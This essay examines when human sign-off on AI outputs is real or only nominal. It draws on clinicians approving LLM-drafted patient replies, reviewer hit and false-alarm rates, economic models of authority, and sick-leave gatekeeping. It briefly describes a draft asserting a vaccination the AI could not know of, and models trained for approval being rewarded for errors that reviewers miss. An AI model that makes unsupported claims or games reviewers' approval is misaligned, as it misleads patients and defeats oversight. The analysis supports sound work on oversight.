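# When expert gatekeepers rubber-stamp AI outputs they cannot evaluate

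## What makes a human checkpoint real or nominal

Human approval is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI systems in high-stakes work, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis that draws on policing. The system drafts a letter, suggests a diagnosis or flags a suspect, and nothing takes effect until a qualified person agrees. This protects people only if that person can tell a sound output from a faulty one and acts on the difference. Doctors faced a similar problem years before language models, when patients began asking them to sign off on treatments the patients had researched online.

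Patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors, now combine the two settings. A large language model (a program that generates text) reads the patient's message and part of the medical record, then drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a case in which a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux worried about constant nausea. The AI draft told her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

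That doctor is a gatekeeper, a person who must approve something before it takes effect. The step at which the doctor approves, changes or refuses the draft is a checkpoint. A doctor who glanced at the polite paragraph about diet and pressed "send", without any check that could have led to a refusal, would have been rubber-stamping. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the study underlying the Dartmouth work, doesn't show how often that happens, because it compared model drafts with replies that clinicians had written and did not observe anyone approving a draft.

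### Measuring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is nominal when approval does not depend on whether the output is sound. Requiring a signature does not by itself make the checkpoint real. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a person the process needs in order to produce anything and a person who can correct what it would otherwise produce. A doctor who must press "send" is automatically the first kind, but whether the doctor is also the second depends on what happens when a draft is wrong.

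We can measure how real a checkpoint is by the reviewer's discrimination, which is the hit rate (the share of faulty outputs the reviewer stops or corrects) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly stops or changes). Statisticians who assess diagnostic tests call this Youden's index. A score of 1 means the reviewer catches every faulty output and leaves every sound one alone. A score of 0 means the reviewer is as likely to intervene on a sound output as on a faulty one, so the checkpoint does no better than chance.

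Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty, and two reviewers each reject 30. One reviewer picks the 30 at random, while the other rejects 30 that are all faulty.

| | Random reviewer | Accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs stopped, of 50 | 1.5 on average | 30 |
| Sound outputs stopped, of 950 | 28.5 on average | 0 |
| Hit rate | 3% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 0% |
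| Discrimination | 0 | 0.6 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Faulty share of what passes | 5.0% | 2.1% |

An approval rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of the AI outputs they see, but one rejects mostly faulty outputs and the other rejects at random. The outputs that the random reviewer approves are, on average, as bad as those submitted. A more useful measure is the reviewer's approval rate for sound outputs minus the approval rate for faulty ones. On average, this difference is zero for the random reviewer, and it is always zero for a reviewer who approves everything or refuses everything.

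A reviewer who objects to tone, length or an unfamiliar phrase will produce much the same figures as one who rejects drafts at random, if those features have nothing to do with the fault. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used message drafts little and edited nearly all of them before sending. That counts against wholesale rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show what share of the faulty drafts they caught, since a doctor can make the greeting warmer and leave a wrong dose unchanged.

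The same caution applies to high agreement. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the briefing calls a classic case of deference to a machine. That may be right, but officers would also agree with the tool frequently if its scores were mostly right and they were checking them carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make this point more generally in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. When reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial. The indicators they propose include review time, override rates and the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect. Only the last bears directly on the hit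 rate. The two reviewers above have identical override rates, and a reviewer can spend a long time on an output without understanding it.

Calculating either rate requires knowing whether each output was correct, which ordinary records seldom show. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) encounter this difficulty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* when they ask how anyone would prove in court that a reviewer had relied too heavily on a machine. A single decision is rarely enough evidence, because a bias shows up only over many decisions. For some decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair, people also disagree about the right answer. Researchers can get around the problem by planting known errors in outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. They still need to include sound outputs to count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

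Another option is to audit a sample of approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. In the worked example, an auditor who sampled 200 approvals from each reviewer would expect about ten faulty outputs from the random reviewer and about four from the accurate one. But the auditor has to be better than the reviewer at spotting faults, and there may be no such person in the fields where the worry is greatest.

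A low score can also come from a reviewer who spots errors quite well but seldom objects. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well people detect something from how readily they act on it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) defines sensitivity as the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion as the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who oversee AI.

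A calculation shows how much the criterion matters. Suppose suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound outputs, and the average faulty output looks 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than the average sound one. A reviewer who draws the line halfway between the two averages stops 77% of faults and 23% of sound outputs, for a discrimination of 0.55. If the reviewer raises the line by 1.5 standard deviations, those figures fall to 23% and 1%, for a discrimination of 0.21, even though faulty outputs look just as suspicious as before. In the batch of 1,000, the strict setting approves nearly 98% of outputs and lets through 39 of the 50 faults. The halfway setting lets through only 11 faults but holds up about 215 sound outputs, which few organisations would tolerate for long.

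Discrimination above zero does not guarantee that a checkpoint is worth having. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed the person alone. The paper uses "humanwashing" for talk of a "human in the loop" that reassures readers without saying what the human does. It advises asking what effect the person has and what evidence shows it.

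### Inability, inattention and acquiescence

A checkpoint can also fail when an unsupported claim looks routine. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health in North Carolina, told The New York Times about an AI draft that assured a patient she had received a hepatitis B vaccine. The AI had no access to her vaccination records, as Futurism recounts, but the sentence looks like something doctors write every day.

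Imagine three doctors who each approve the same AI draft, the first through inability, the second through inattention and the third through acquiescence. The first has no vaccination record to consult, so could not tell a faulty draft from a sound one even after reading it carefully. The second could open the record in a few seconds but has a full inbox and doesn't. The third remembers that the patient missed her appointment and suspects the draft is wrong, but sends it anyway because rewriting it would take time or because the clinic wants to see the tool in use.

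The patient receives the same false reassurance from all three doctors, but a remedy for one does little for the others. The first needs the record, or a colleague who has it, because more time would not help a doctor with nothing to look at. The second needs more time, fewer drafts, or a prompt that points to the claim worth checking. The consequences of refusing have to change for the third, who already doubts the answer and would not benefit from more training.

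The discrimination score does not show which failure produced it, but a follow-up can. The reviewer examines the same output again with no time limit and gives a private opinion that carries no consequences. If they find the fault only on this unhurried reading, that points to inattention. If they say they had doubts the first time, the problem was acquiescence. If they never find the fault, the likely problem is inability. Self-reports after the fact are unreliable, so this method sorts the failures only roughly.

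Other frameworks make similar distinctions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly, whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether intervention is feasible. Missing or misread cues produce inability, unnoticed cues produce inattention, and a lack of willingness produces acquiescence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). By that summary, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power has no counterpart among the three failures, because a person who cannot block an output is not a gatekeeper.

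In practice, the failures occur together. The EDPS briefing describes operators who do not override a system because they feel unqualified to challenge it, and others who fear the consequences if the system later proves right. A doctor can easily be both unsure of the answer and aware that a wrong refusal will attract more notice than a wrong approval.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, is a cause of these failures, not a fourth kind. It can lead a reviewer to stop looking for contrary evidence or to give it too little weight. It cannot explain the case of the doctor with no record, who had no contrary evidence to ignore. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists understand the bias mainly as misplaced attention, with causes that include tiredness, workload, training, interface design and whether the person must answer for the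 outcome. They also warn about overcorrection. A reviewer who has learned to distrust the machine may catch more errors but also reject more sound outputs.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. If errors are rare, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few that occur. In the worked example, if the number of faults halves from 50 to 25 but the accurate reviewer's hit rate slips from 60% to 20% as attention drifts, 20 faulty outputs still get through, as many as before the system improved.

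### Patients' requests and AI outputs

A doctor is in much the same position when a patient asks for a particular drug as when a language model drafts a reply. In both cases, the proposal comes from someone or something else and takes effect only if the doctor approves it, and the doctor has little time. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025 and that office visits also rose.

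Refusing is also harder than approving. A doctor who turns down a patient has to explain why and may worry about a complaint or a lawsuit. A doctor who turns down a draft has to write the message, or at least repair the draft. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only if the physician edits less than 30% of the content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies by Tai-Seale and colleagues, in which access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and no change in the time spent replying. The physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits, so some of the extra time probably went into real scrutiny, but it also used up the time the drafts were meant to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* makes the general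 objection that real review requires the time, attention and expertise that the purchaser hoped to free up. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets may reward quick acceptance.

The comparison between a patient's request and a model's draft is limited, because a patient has preferences and a right to be heard. When two treatments are about equally good medically, the patient's wish can make one of them the right choice, and a doctor who follows it has not failed as a gatekeeper. So when doctors approve patients' requests, some of the approvals are proper deference and others are acquiescence, and the two can be told apart only when the request is clearly medically unsound. A model's draft has no comparable claim on the doctor, so deferring to it is worthwhile only insofar as it is likely to be right.

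Patients can also answer questions about their own symptoms, and they usually know that they made the request. With AI drafts, they may not know that a machine was involved. By September 2024, about 15,000 physicians and assistants at more than 150 US health systems were using one drafting tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Critics bristle over creating MyChart messages with AI*, and most of those systems did not disclose it. Some feared that a disclaimer would look like an excuse for not vetting messages properly. Without disclosure, patients have less reason to question a sentence about a vaccine.

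Volume also affects whether a checkpoint is real. A patient makes a request now and then, while a drafting tool can produce a reply to every incoming message. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. For AI agents, which plan and act over long tasks, it says that approving every action is impossible.

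An AI system may also have been trained to win approval. Developers commonly adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers the raters like, including those with errors they fail to notice. The message drafts are a milder case. Seegmiller and colleagues scored drafts by how much text a clinician would have to add or delete, and adapted models to improve that score. The score compared each draft with a reply a clinician had written, which is a better target than a click on "send". Dartmouth reports that adapting models to individual physicians cut editing by 26%. But editing can fall because the drafts have become more accurate or because they sound more like the doctor reading them, and a doctor skimming a familiar-sounding paragraph may find it hard to tell which has happened.

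## Theories of why an uninformed reviewer approves

A reviewer who approves something without understanding it may still be making a sensible choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this is so for managers and their subordinates by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies the distinction to AI in research, where a person's approval has substance only if they can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

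### Better proposals get less scrutiny

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent looks for projects and proposes one. At a checkpoint, the principal is the gatekeeper, and the agent is the patient or AI system making the proposal. All the projects look alike at first and some would do real damage, so nobody picks one blindly. The agent learns what every project is worth with probability e, and otherwise proposes nothing. The principal can also investigate, and learns what the projects are worth with probability E. This takes effort g(E), which rises more and more steeply as she gets closer to certainty.

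The reviewer's best project is worth B to her. An informed agent proposes the project he likes best, which is worth aB to her on average, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two projects are relevant, one worth B to the reviewer and the other worth nothing to her, so a is the chance that the agent's favourite is also hers.

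If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her best project and gets B. If she learns nothing and the agent has a proposal, she approves it and gets aB on average. Her expected utility is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E).

Approving without checking is worth eaB to the reviewer, and finding out for herself is worth B, so the return to scrutiny is B(1 − ea). She keeps investigating until a little more certainty is no longer worth the extra effort.

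Suppose B is 100 and g(E) is 50E². Becoming slightly more certain then takes effort at a rate of 100E, and she stops at E = 1 − ea. The table compares an ordinary agent with a much better one.

| | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is informed, e | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Congruence, a | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Value of approving without checking | 72 | 97 |
| Return to scrutiny | 28 | about 3 |
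| Chance that the principal finds out for herself | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Her utility, after the cost of checking | 76 | 97 |

In the right-hand column, the principal is no lazier or less able, but she gives the better system about a ninth as much scrutiny. Her discrimination (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) falls by the same factor. She stops every unsuitable proposal and no suitable one when she knows the payoffs, and approves everything when she doesn't, so her discrimination equals E, the probability that she knows them. When E is 0.03, she stops only 3% of unsuitable proposals, which makes the checkpoint almost nominal.

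She is also better off, at 97 instead of 76. Falling scrutiny doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong, but it becomes a problem when other people still treat her approval as a safeguard.

These figures assume that the principal investigates while the agent is still working, so she sometimes finds a good project when he has found none. Most people who review AI output start only when it arrives, a case Aghion and Tirole also cover. Once the agent has made a proposal, approving it unchecked is worth aB, and the return to scrutiny is B(1 − a), which does not depend on e. That return is 20 with the ordinary agent and 2 with the better one, so she checks with probability 0.20 and 0.02 respectively. With the ordinary agent, 20% of proposals are unsuitable, and she approves most of those (16% of all proposals). With the better one, 2% are unsuitable, and she approves nearly all of those.

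*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model for workers who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI system's answer, or check the answer and redo it if they find an error. The gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate and also depends on how likely the worker is to get the task right when redoing it, since finding an error is of little use if the worker cannot fix it. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If that rose to 95%, the error rate would fall to a seventh, and a worker would need to be seven times as good at spotting errors before any checking was worth the effort. A slight improvement in the AI can also move a worker who is poor at checking straight from doing the job by hand to passing on the answer without checking it.

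People seem to decide whether to check roughly by weighing the effort against the likely consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more obvious. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked another Claude model's drafts. When the experimenters told it the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though not exactly as their theory predicted. At a 5% error rate, the options were nearly tied, since a full check would take 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of those cases.

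Paying reviewers for correct results becomes a very expensive way to motivate checking as the AI improves. Suppose a thorough check costs the reviewer $10 worth of effort and catches every error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the check changes the result in one case out of ten, so the bonus for a correct result has to be at least $100. At 99% it has to be at least $1,000, and the employer pays it on nearly every case, including all those the AI got right without help. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

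### Overload and urgency

A principal with many agents has to divide her attention. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the burden of investigating depends on her total effort across all of them. With the same numbers as before and ten ordinary agents instead of one, her total effort stays the same, but her chance of successfully checking any one agent falls from 0.28 to 0.028.

The reviewer scrutinizes the ten mediocre agents about as little as the single excellent one, but their proposals are ten times as likely to be unsuitable. Patients therefore face much less risk if their doctor uses one very good drafting tool than if the doctor uses ten mediocre ones.

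Aghion and Tirole think that some overload is good for a firm. An agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so less scrutiny means more initiative. A boss's promise not to interfere is hard to believe unless she has too many subordinates to supervise closely. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI review. A deployed language model does not search harder because its reviewer is busy, so an overloaded reviewer loses control without getting more initiative in return. The people who build the model might respond, but their incentives come from sales and contracts at least as much as from one doctor's workload.

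Urgency favors approval because waiting delays earnings. Suppose a project earns money from the day it starts until a rival makes it obsolete, and the principal can investigate only after the agent has proposed it. Each hour of study costs her an hour of earnings but gives her some chance of finding a better choice and benefiting from it for the remaining time. If she initially finds the answer at a rate of once an hour, and we ignore interest, she should approve at once whenever the project's useful life in hours is less than a/(1 − a). That threshold is four hours when a is 0.8 and 49 hours when a is 0.98, so a reviewer with an excellent system should immediately approve any project that will be obsolete within two days.

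Timing can matter even when the decision isn't urgent. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. They also suggest that an agent with an unsuitable project might delay proposing it until there is little time to examine it, although the delay could arouse suspicion.

The model explains inattention well, and it also explains inability if we assume that learning takes prohibitive effort. It leaves out acquiescence, because an informed principal in the model always overrules a proposal she dislikes, but a doctor who suspects a draft is wrong may send it anyway.

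### When the reviewer has no way to check

Doctors who certify sick leave often cannot be certain that a patient is ill, however thoroughly they investigate. *Healer or Gatekeeper?* (Carlsen and Nyborg, 2017) models a doctor whose patients report pain, nausea or exhaustion. Only the patient can feel these symptoms, and for some conditions, possibly including migraine, the doctor has only the patient's account to go on. A healthy worker who wants time off (a "shirker" in the paper) can describe the same symptoms, and the doctor then cannot tell the two patients apart.

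The model is generous to the doctors. They are perfectly competent, diagnosis costs them no effort, and they don't mind whether patients like them. They care about their income, about healing people and, to varying degrees, about being good gatekeepers. They choose between two strategies:

- **Trust:** the doctor issues a certificate whenever the reported symptoms and the test results together call for rest.
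- **Mistrust:** the doctor does the same, but refuses if the case for rest depends on the patient's account alone.

When no test can confirm a patient's claim, a trusting doctor approves it and a mistrusting doctor refuses it, so neither separates the sick from the shirkers.

Suppose 4% of workers have an unverifiable illness that needs rest, and 2% would shirk if every doctor trusted patients. Doctors who trust would then heal two sick workers for every shirker they certify. A doctor will prefer mistrust only if she minds one unjustified certificate more than twice as much as she values healing one patient. If no doctor feels that strongly, every doctor trusts. More generally, all doctors trust when the strongest gatekeeping preference among them (how much a doctor minds an unjustified certificate relative to how much she values healing a patient) is no greater than the ratio of unverifiably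 sick workers to potential shirkers.

If a few doctors feel more strongly, they mistrust their patients, and some healthy workers no longer find it worth seeing a doctor. With fewer shirkers among their patients, the remaining doctors have more reason to trust. The later journal version, *Why physicians are lousy gatekeepers* (2020), finds that some doctors trust their patients under any values put into the model, and that all doctors do under many values. Trusting doctors need not lead to a large number of false claims, because plenty of healthy people dislike lying, enjoy their work or worry about their careers.

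The result is more extreme when patients can find out which doctors are strict. Shirkers avoid strict doctors, and so do the sick, who don't know before the appointment whether a test will confirm their illness. A strict doctor therefore loses all her patients, her income and any chance to heal anyone. Her strictness doesn't reduce shirking either, because the shirkers see someone else. If 10% of workers are sick in total, the doctor in the example would now have to mind an unjustified certificate more than five times as much as she values healing a patient to be strict, even if she didn't care about money. This assumes that the trusting doctors have room for everyone. If they don't, the strict doctors get the remaining patients.

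Norwegian records support the part about patient choice. *The market for paid sick leave* (2017), by Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, finds that a reputation for leniency increases demand for a doctor's services, and that doctors are more lenient where there is more competition. According to IZA, the research institute that issued an earlier version, they estimate that putting all Norwegian general practitioners on fixed salaries would cut sickness absence by roughly 3–4%. Most absence is presumably genuine, so this could be a sizeable part of the unjustified absence. Salaries do not remove the whole effect, though. Brekke, Holmas and colleagues found that doctors whose pay depended on activity were 12 percentage points more likely to offer sick leave in their own practice than when they worked at an emergency centre, and doctors on fixed salaries were still 8 points more likely.

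Carlsen and Nyborg also explain why incentives fall short even without competition. A bonus for refusing sick leave can move a doctor from trust to mistrust, but she then refuses the sick along with the shirkers. In signal detection terms, the bonus shifts her criterion while her sensitivity stays at zero. Better medical training doesn't help in the model, because its doctors already have perfect medical knowledge. Real doctors don't, so training may help some of them with other cases, but it won't let them feel a patient's pain. In *The cost of saying no*, general practitioners say they cannot contest symptoms they cannot observe. None of the 28 Norwegian doctors whom Carlsen and Nyborg quote from could recall refusing a short sick leave.

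An effective remedy has to bring in new information or change who applies. Carlsen and Nyborg consider a weak clue, such as a patient who avoids eye contact. Acting on it would catch some shirkers but also turn away sick people who happen to be shy. An insurer could also stop covering illnesses that no test can confirm. This would in effect require doctors to mistrust every patient who reports one, and it would shift the moral burden from the doctor to the insurer. *Why physicians are lousy gatekeepers* suggests that making unjustified leave less attractive to healthy workers may work better than urging doctors to be strict.

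### From sick notes to AI outputs

In an AI output, the counterpart of the unverifiable symptom is a claim the reviewer cannot check. A doctor without the vaccination record could not check the assurance about the hepatitis B vaccine. Nor can a reviewer check a risk score whose inputs the vendor keeps secret, or a finding based on a pattern in a scan that no human reader can see. A reviewer who accepts all such claims follows the trust strategy, and one who strikes them all out follows the mistrust strategy. As with the sick notes, neither strategy distinguishes true claims from false ones.

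There is usually more evidence for checking an AI system's claim than for checking a patient's report of a headache. If a draft says that a patient was vaccinated, for example, it could link to the vaccination record. Whether a reviewer can verify a claim therefore depends partly on how the designers built the product and what the clinic paid for. The link needs to lead to evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. A model's statement that it is 95% confident is closer to a second claim from the same system than to independent evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

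The larger difference is that an AI system does not need treatment. Carlsen and Nyborg's doctors trust their patients because they would otherwise leave sick people untreated. A doctor who deletes an unsupported sentence from an AI draft harms nobody and loses perhaps a minute. By the same calculation, mistrust is then the better choice far more often, and a clinic could reasonably tell its doctors to delete every claim they cannot trace. The reason to trust returns when rejecting the output would hurt the patient it concerns. A radiologist who dismisses a tumour flag because she can't see anything on the scan may be leaving a sick patient untreated.

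Shirkers also adapt to lenient doctors, while a deployed model does not make more errors because its reviewers have become careless. Training a model to win approval can make it adapt too, because lax reviewers then reward the errors they miss.

Managers might also choose reviewers much as patients choose doctors. A manager who wants drafts cleared quickly could send more of them to the doctors who sign fastest, leaving a strict reviewer with little to review. The sick-leave studies make this plausible, but they are about patients choosing doctors and provide no evidence that managers do the same.

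### When deference is justified

If the system is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer may do best to approve everything. Suppose an AI and a doctor each choose between the same two diagnoses, the AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23% of cases. The AI will be right in 19% and the doctor in 4%. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would cut accuracy from 95% to 80%. If the two answers are all she has to go on, she should approve the AI's diagnosis even when she disagrees with it.

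This conclusion depends on the doctor knowing nothing that the AI doesn't. If she has just heard that the patient stopped taking the drug last week, she has information the AI lacked, and her disagreement deserves much more weight than her average accuracy suggests. The AI also has to be better on the kind of case at hand. A system that is right 95% of the time overall could be right only half the time on rare diseases, and a doctor who defers to it on those because of the overall figure is making a mistake. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate an AI delegate too much, and that the harm to their institution spreads.

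The case for deference also weakens when a bad approval is much worse than a refusal. Aghion and Tirole's principal always approves when she is uninformed because an unsuitable project is never worse for her than no project. Suppose instead that she still gains 100 from a suitable project but loses 400 from an unsuitable one. She should then approve blindly only if more than 80% of proposals are suitable. If she loses 10,000 from an unsuitable project, the threshold is 99%, and she should refuse even the better agent, whose proposals are suitable 98% of the time.

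An uninformed reviewer can ask for partial proof instead of refusing outright. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one of the projects would harm the principal. If the agent has evidence that she could verify, she can withhold approval until he shows her which project is harmful, then rubber-stamp his choice among the rest. Similarly, a doctor who can't judge a whole recommendation might insist on proof that a proposed drug does not interact dangerously with the patient's other medicines, and leave the choice among safe drugs to the system.

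Unchecked approval can also be rational for the worker but not for the employer, because in Huang and colleagues' model the worker usually has less to lose from an error. They illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts' full set of labels in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% when working alone. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about the accuracy of AI-assisted radiology, but it illustrates how a clinician can save time while patients bear the extra errors.

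When all these conditions hold, the reviewer should defer, so the checkpoint is nominal by definition. The patient's protection comes from whoever tested the system and decided it was good enough. Keeping the signature may still serve some administrative purpose, but it can also leave the reviewer answering for outcomes she had no meaningful control over, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* puts it.

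### Gates that never refuse

A gatekeeper who never refuses may still have a great deal of influence. If the people making proposals know that she would catch a bad one, they may send her only good ones, leaving her nothing to refuse. Her record would then look the same as that of a powerless gatekeeper, who would approve bad proposals too. Aghion and Tirole warn of this problem with measuring who really has control by how often a superior overrules subordinates, since a low count may mean that subordinates censor themselves.

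Review deters a proposer only if the proposer expects it, dislikes being refused and can tell in advance what the gatekeeper would reject. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model with models of tax evasion and embezzlement, in which both sides know from the start what counts as wrongdoing and closer monitoring makes people behave better. In their model, nobody knows at first which projects are good, and closer monitoring mainly discourages the agent from looking for them.

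The gatekeeper must also have a real chance of noticing a bad proposal. Suppose a proposer gains 1 if a bad proposal gets through. A penalty of about 2.6 is enough to deter him if the reviewer catches 28% of bad proposals, but the penalty has to exceed 32 if she catches only 3%. If a reviewer has stopped checking because proposals are so good, they may be good only because proposers believe she still checks.

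Sick leave offers some evidence on deterrence, because doctors rarely refuse it. Hartman, Hesselius and Johansson (2013), in *Effects of eligibility screening in the sickness insurance*, analysed an experiment on 270,000 people in Sweden. The treated group, selected by date of birth, needed a doctor's certificate from day 15 of an absence instead of day 8. Their absences lasted 0.6 days longer on average. In an earlier paper on the experiment, Hesselius, Johansson and Hartman (2005) put the increase at 6.6% and found no effect on how many absences people started. Requiring a certificate earlier therefore seems to shorten absences, even if doctors hardly ever refuse one. This may not be because of deterrence, though, since the appointment is a nuisance and a doctor may persuade a patient to go back to work without refusing anything.

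*Self‐certification versus physician certification of sick leave for reducing sickness absence*, a Cochrane review, found five studies with inconsistent results and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *Skipping the doctor* (2021) examined a Norwegian reform that let employees certify their own leave for longer. Absence did not rise much, and among women it fell. The employer introduced a counselling programme at the same time, so counselling may have replaced the doctor as a check on leave.

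The Dutch evidence is clearer, but it concerns screening that became stricter. *Screening disability insurance applications* (de Jong, Lindeboom and van der Klaauw, 2006) reports on an experiment in which case workers in two of 26 regions screened applications more stringently. Long-term absence and applications for disability insurance both fell. In another version of the paper, de Jong and colleagues attribute part of this to people who screened themselves out before applying. This supports the idea that reviewers who examine applications deter some people from applying, but it does not show that a signature alone deters anyone.

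An AI system in use generally meets few of these conditions. A doctor doesn't deter a drafting tool that produces the same text whether or not the doctor will read it. The company that sells the tool might be deterred if hospitals reported errors and cancelled contracts over them. Developers could feed refusals back into training, which would make the system less likely to repeat the faults reviewers catch but wouldn't address the faults they can't see. Planting errors can show whether a rubber stamp is powerful or powerless, because a powerful reviewer who has had nothing else to refuse should still refuse the planted errors.

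## What doctors say they do with patients' requests

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer who knows a proposal is bad always overrules it, but doctors say they often don't. Between November 2000 and February 2001, researchers mailed a questionnaire and a $35 check to 2,000 US physicians picked at random from a national list. They got 1,050 replies (53%) and published the results in 2003.

Half of the doctors answered questions about the last patient who had brought information from the internet to a visit, and 430 could recall one. Because the questions were about the last such patient, doctors were less able to choose a flattering example, though the answers still relied on memory. Nine in ten of these patients wanted the doctor's opinion. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral to a specialist (13%). The doctors did what the patient wanted completely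 in 23% of cases, partially in 59% and not at all in 18%.

The researchers also asked whether the doctor had thought the request inappropriate for the patient's health.

| What the doctor did | Request judged inappropriate (128 cases) | Other requests (273 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied completely | 4% | 32% |
| Complied partially | 59% | 59% |
| Refused | 37% | 9% |

The doctors' opinions clearly affected what they did, since they refused requests four times as often when they thought them inappropriate. If we count a request as faulty when the doctor thought it inappropriate, the hit rate is 37% and the false-alarm rate is 9%, a difference of 0.28. If we also count partial compliance as stopping the request, the rates rise to 96% and 68%, but the difference is still 0.28 because partial compliance was equally common for both kinds of request.

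This number measures how far doctors acted on their doubts about patients' requests. A doctor who failed to recognize a bad request would have counted it as appropriate, so the survey can detect when doctors went along with requests they doubted, but not when they were unable to recognize bad ones.

Doctors gave in to between 4% and 63% of the requests they thought inappropriate, depending on how many of the cases where they "partially" complied count as giving in. A doctor could tick "partially" after answering a request for a back scan with exercises and the promise of a scan if the pain lasted another six weeks, which would be good medicine. But a doctor who prescribed five days of a useless antibiotic instead of ten could tick the same box.

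Doctors were less likely to comply completely when patients wanted more than an opinion. Only 9% of patients who wanted a test, a referral or a change of medication got everything they asked for, compared with 37% of those who wanted only an opinion.

### The price of refusing

The doctors also rated how each visit had gone.

| The doctor's view of the visit | Complied completely | Complied partially | Refused |
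|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the patient worsened | 0% | 6% | 27% |
| Visit became less time-efficient | 27% | 36% | 59% |
| Quality of care worsened | 1% | 4% | 15% |

Some of the damage to relationships would probably have happened even if doctors hadn't refused. Doctors mostly refused requests they thought inappropriate, and the relationship worsened in 25% of visits with such a request, compared with 1% of the other visits. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the doctor thought the request inappropriate, and for other factors, the odds of a worse relationship were still about four times as high when the doctor refused (the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

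The evidence on time is weaker. The researchers found that inappropriate requests were independently associated with lost time, with an odds ratio of 2.5. Refusal was not among the independent factors they found, although the table links it to lost time. An inappropriate request may therefore take up time however the doctor answers it, and agreeing to it may save less time than doctors expect. Doctors who lacked time to discuss the information refused about as often as those who had enough (19% and 17% of cases), but they complied fully less often and partially more often.

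About 17% of the doctors (68) felt that the patient was challenging their authority. Of these, 35% reported a worse relationship with the patient and 71% reported lost time, compared with 3% and 32% of the other doctors. Feeling challenged was the strongest predictor of a worse relationship, with an odds ratio of 14.9, but because the group was small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40. Doctors who felt challenged also refused more often, but feeling challenged did not independently predict refusal.

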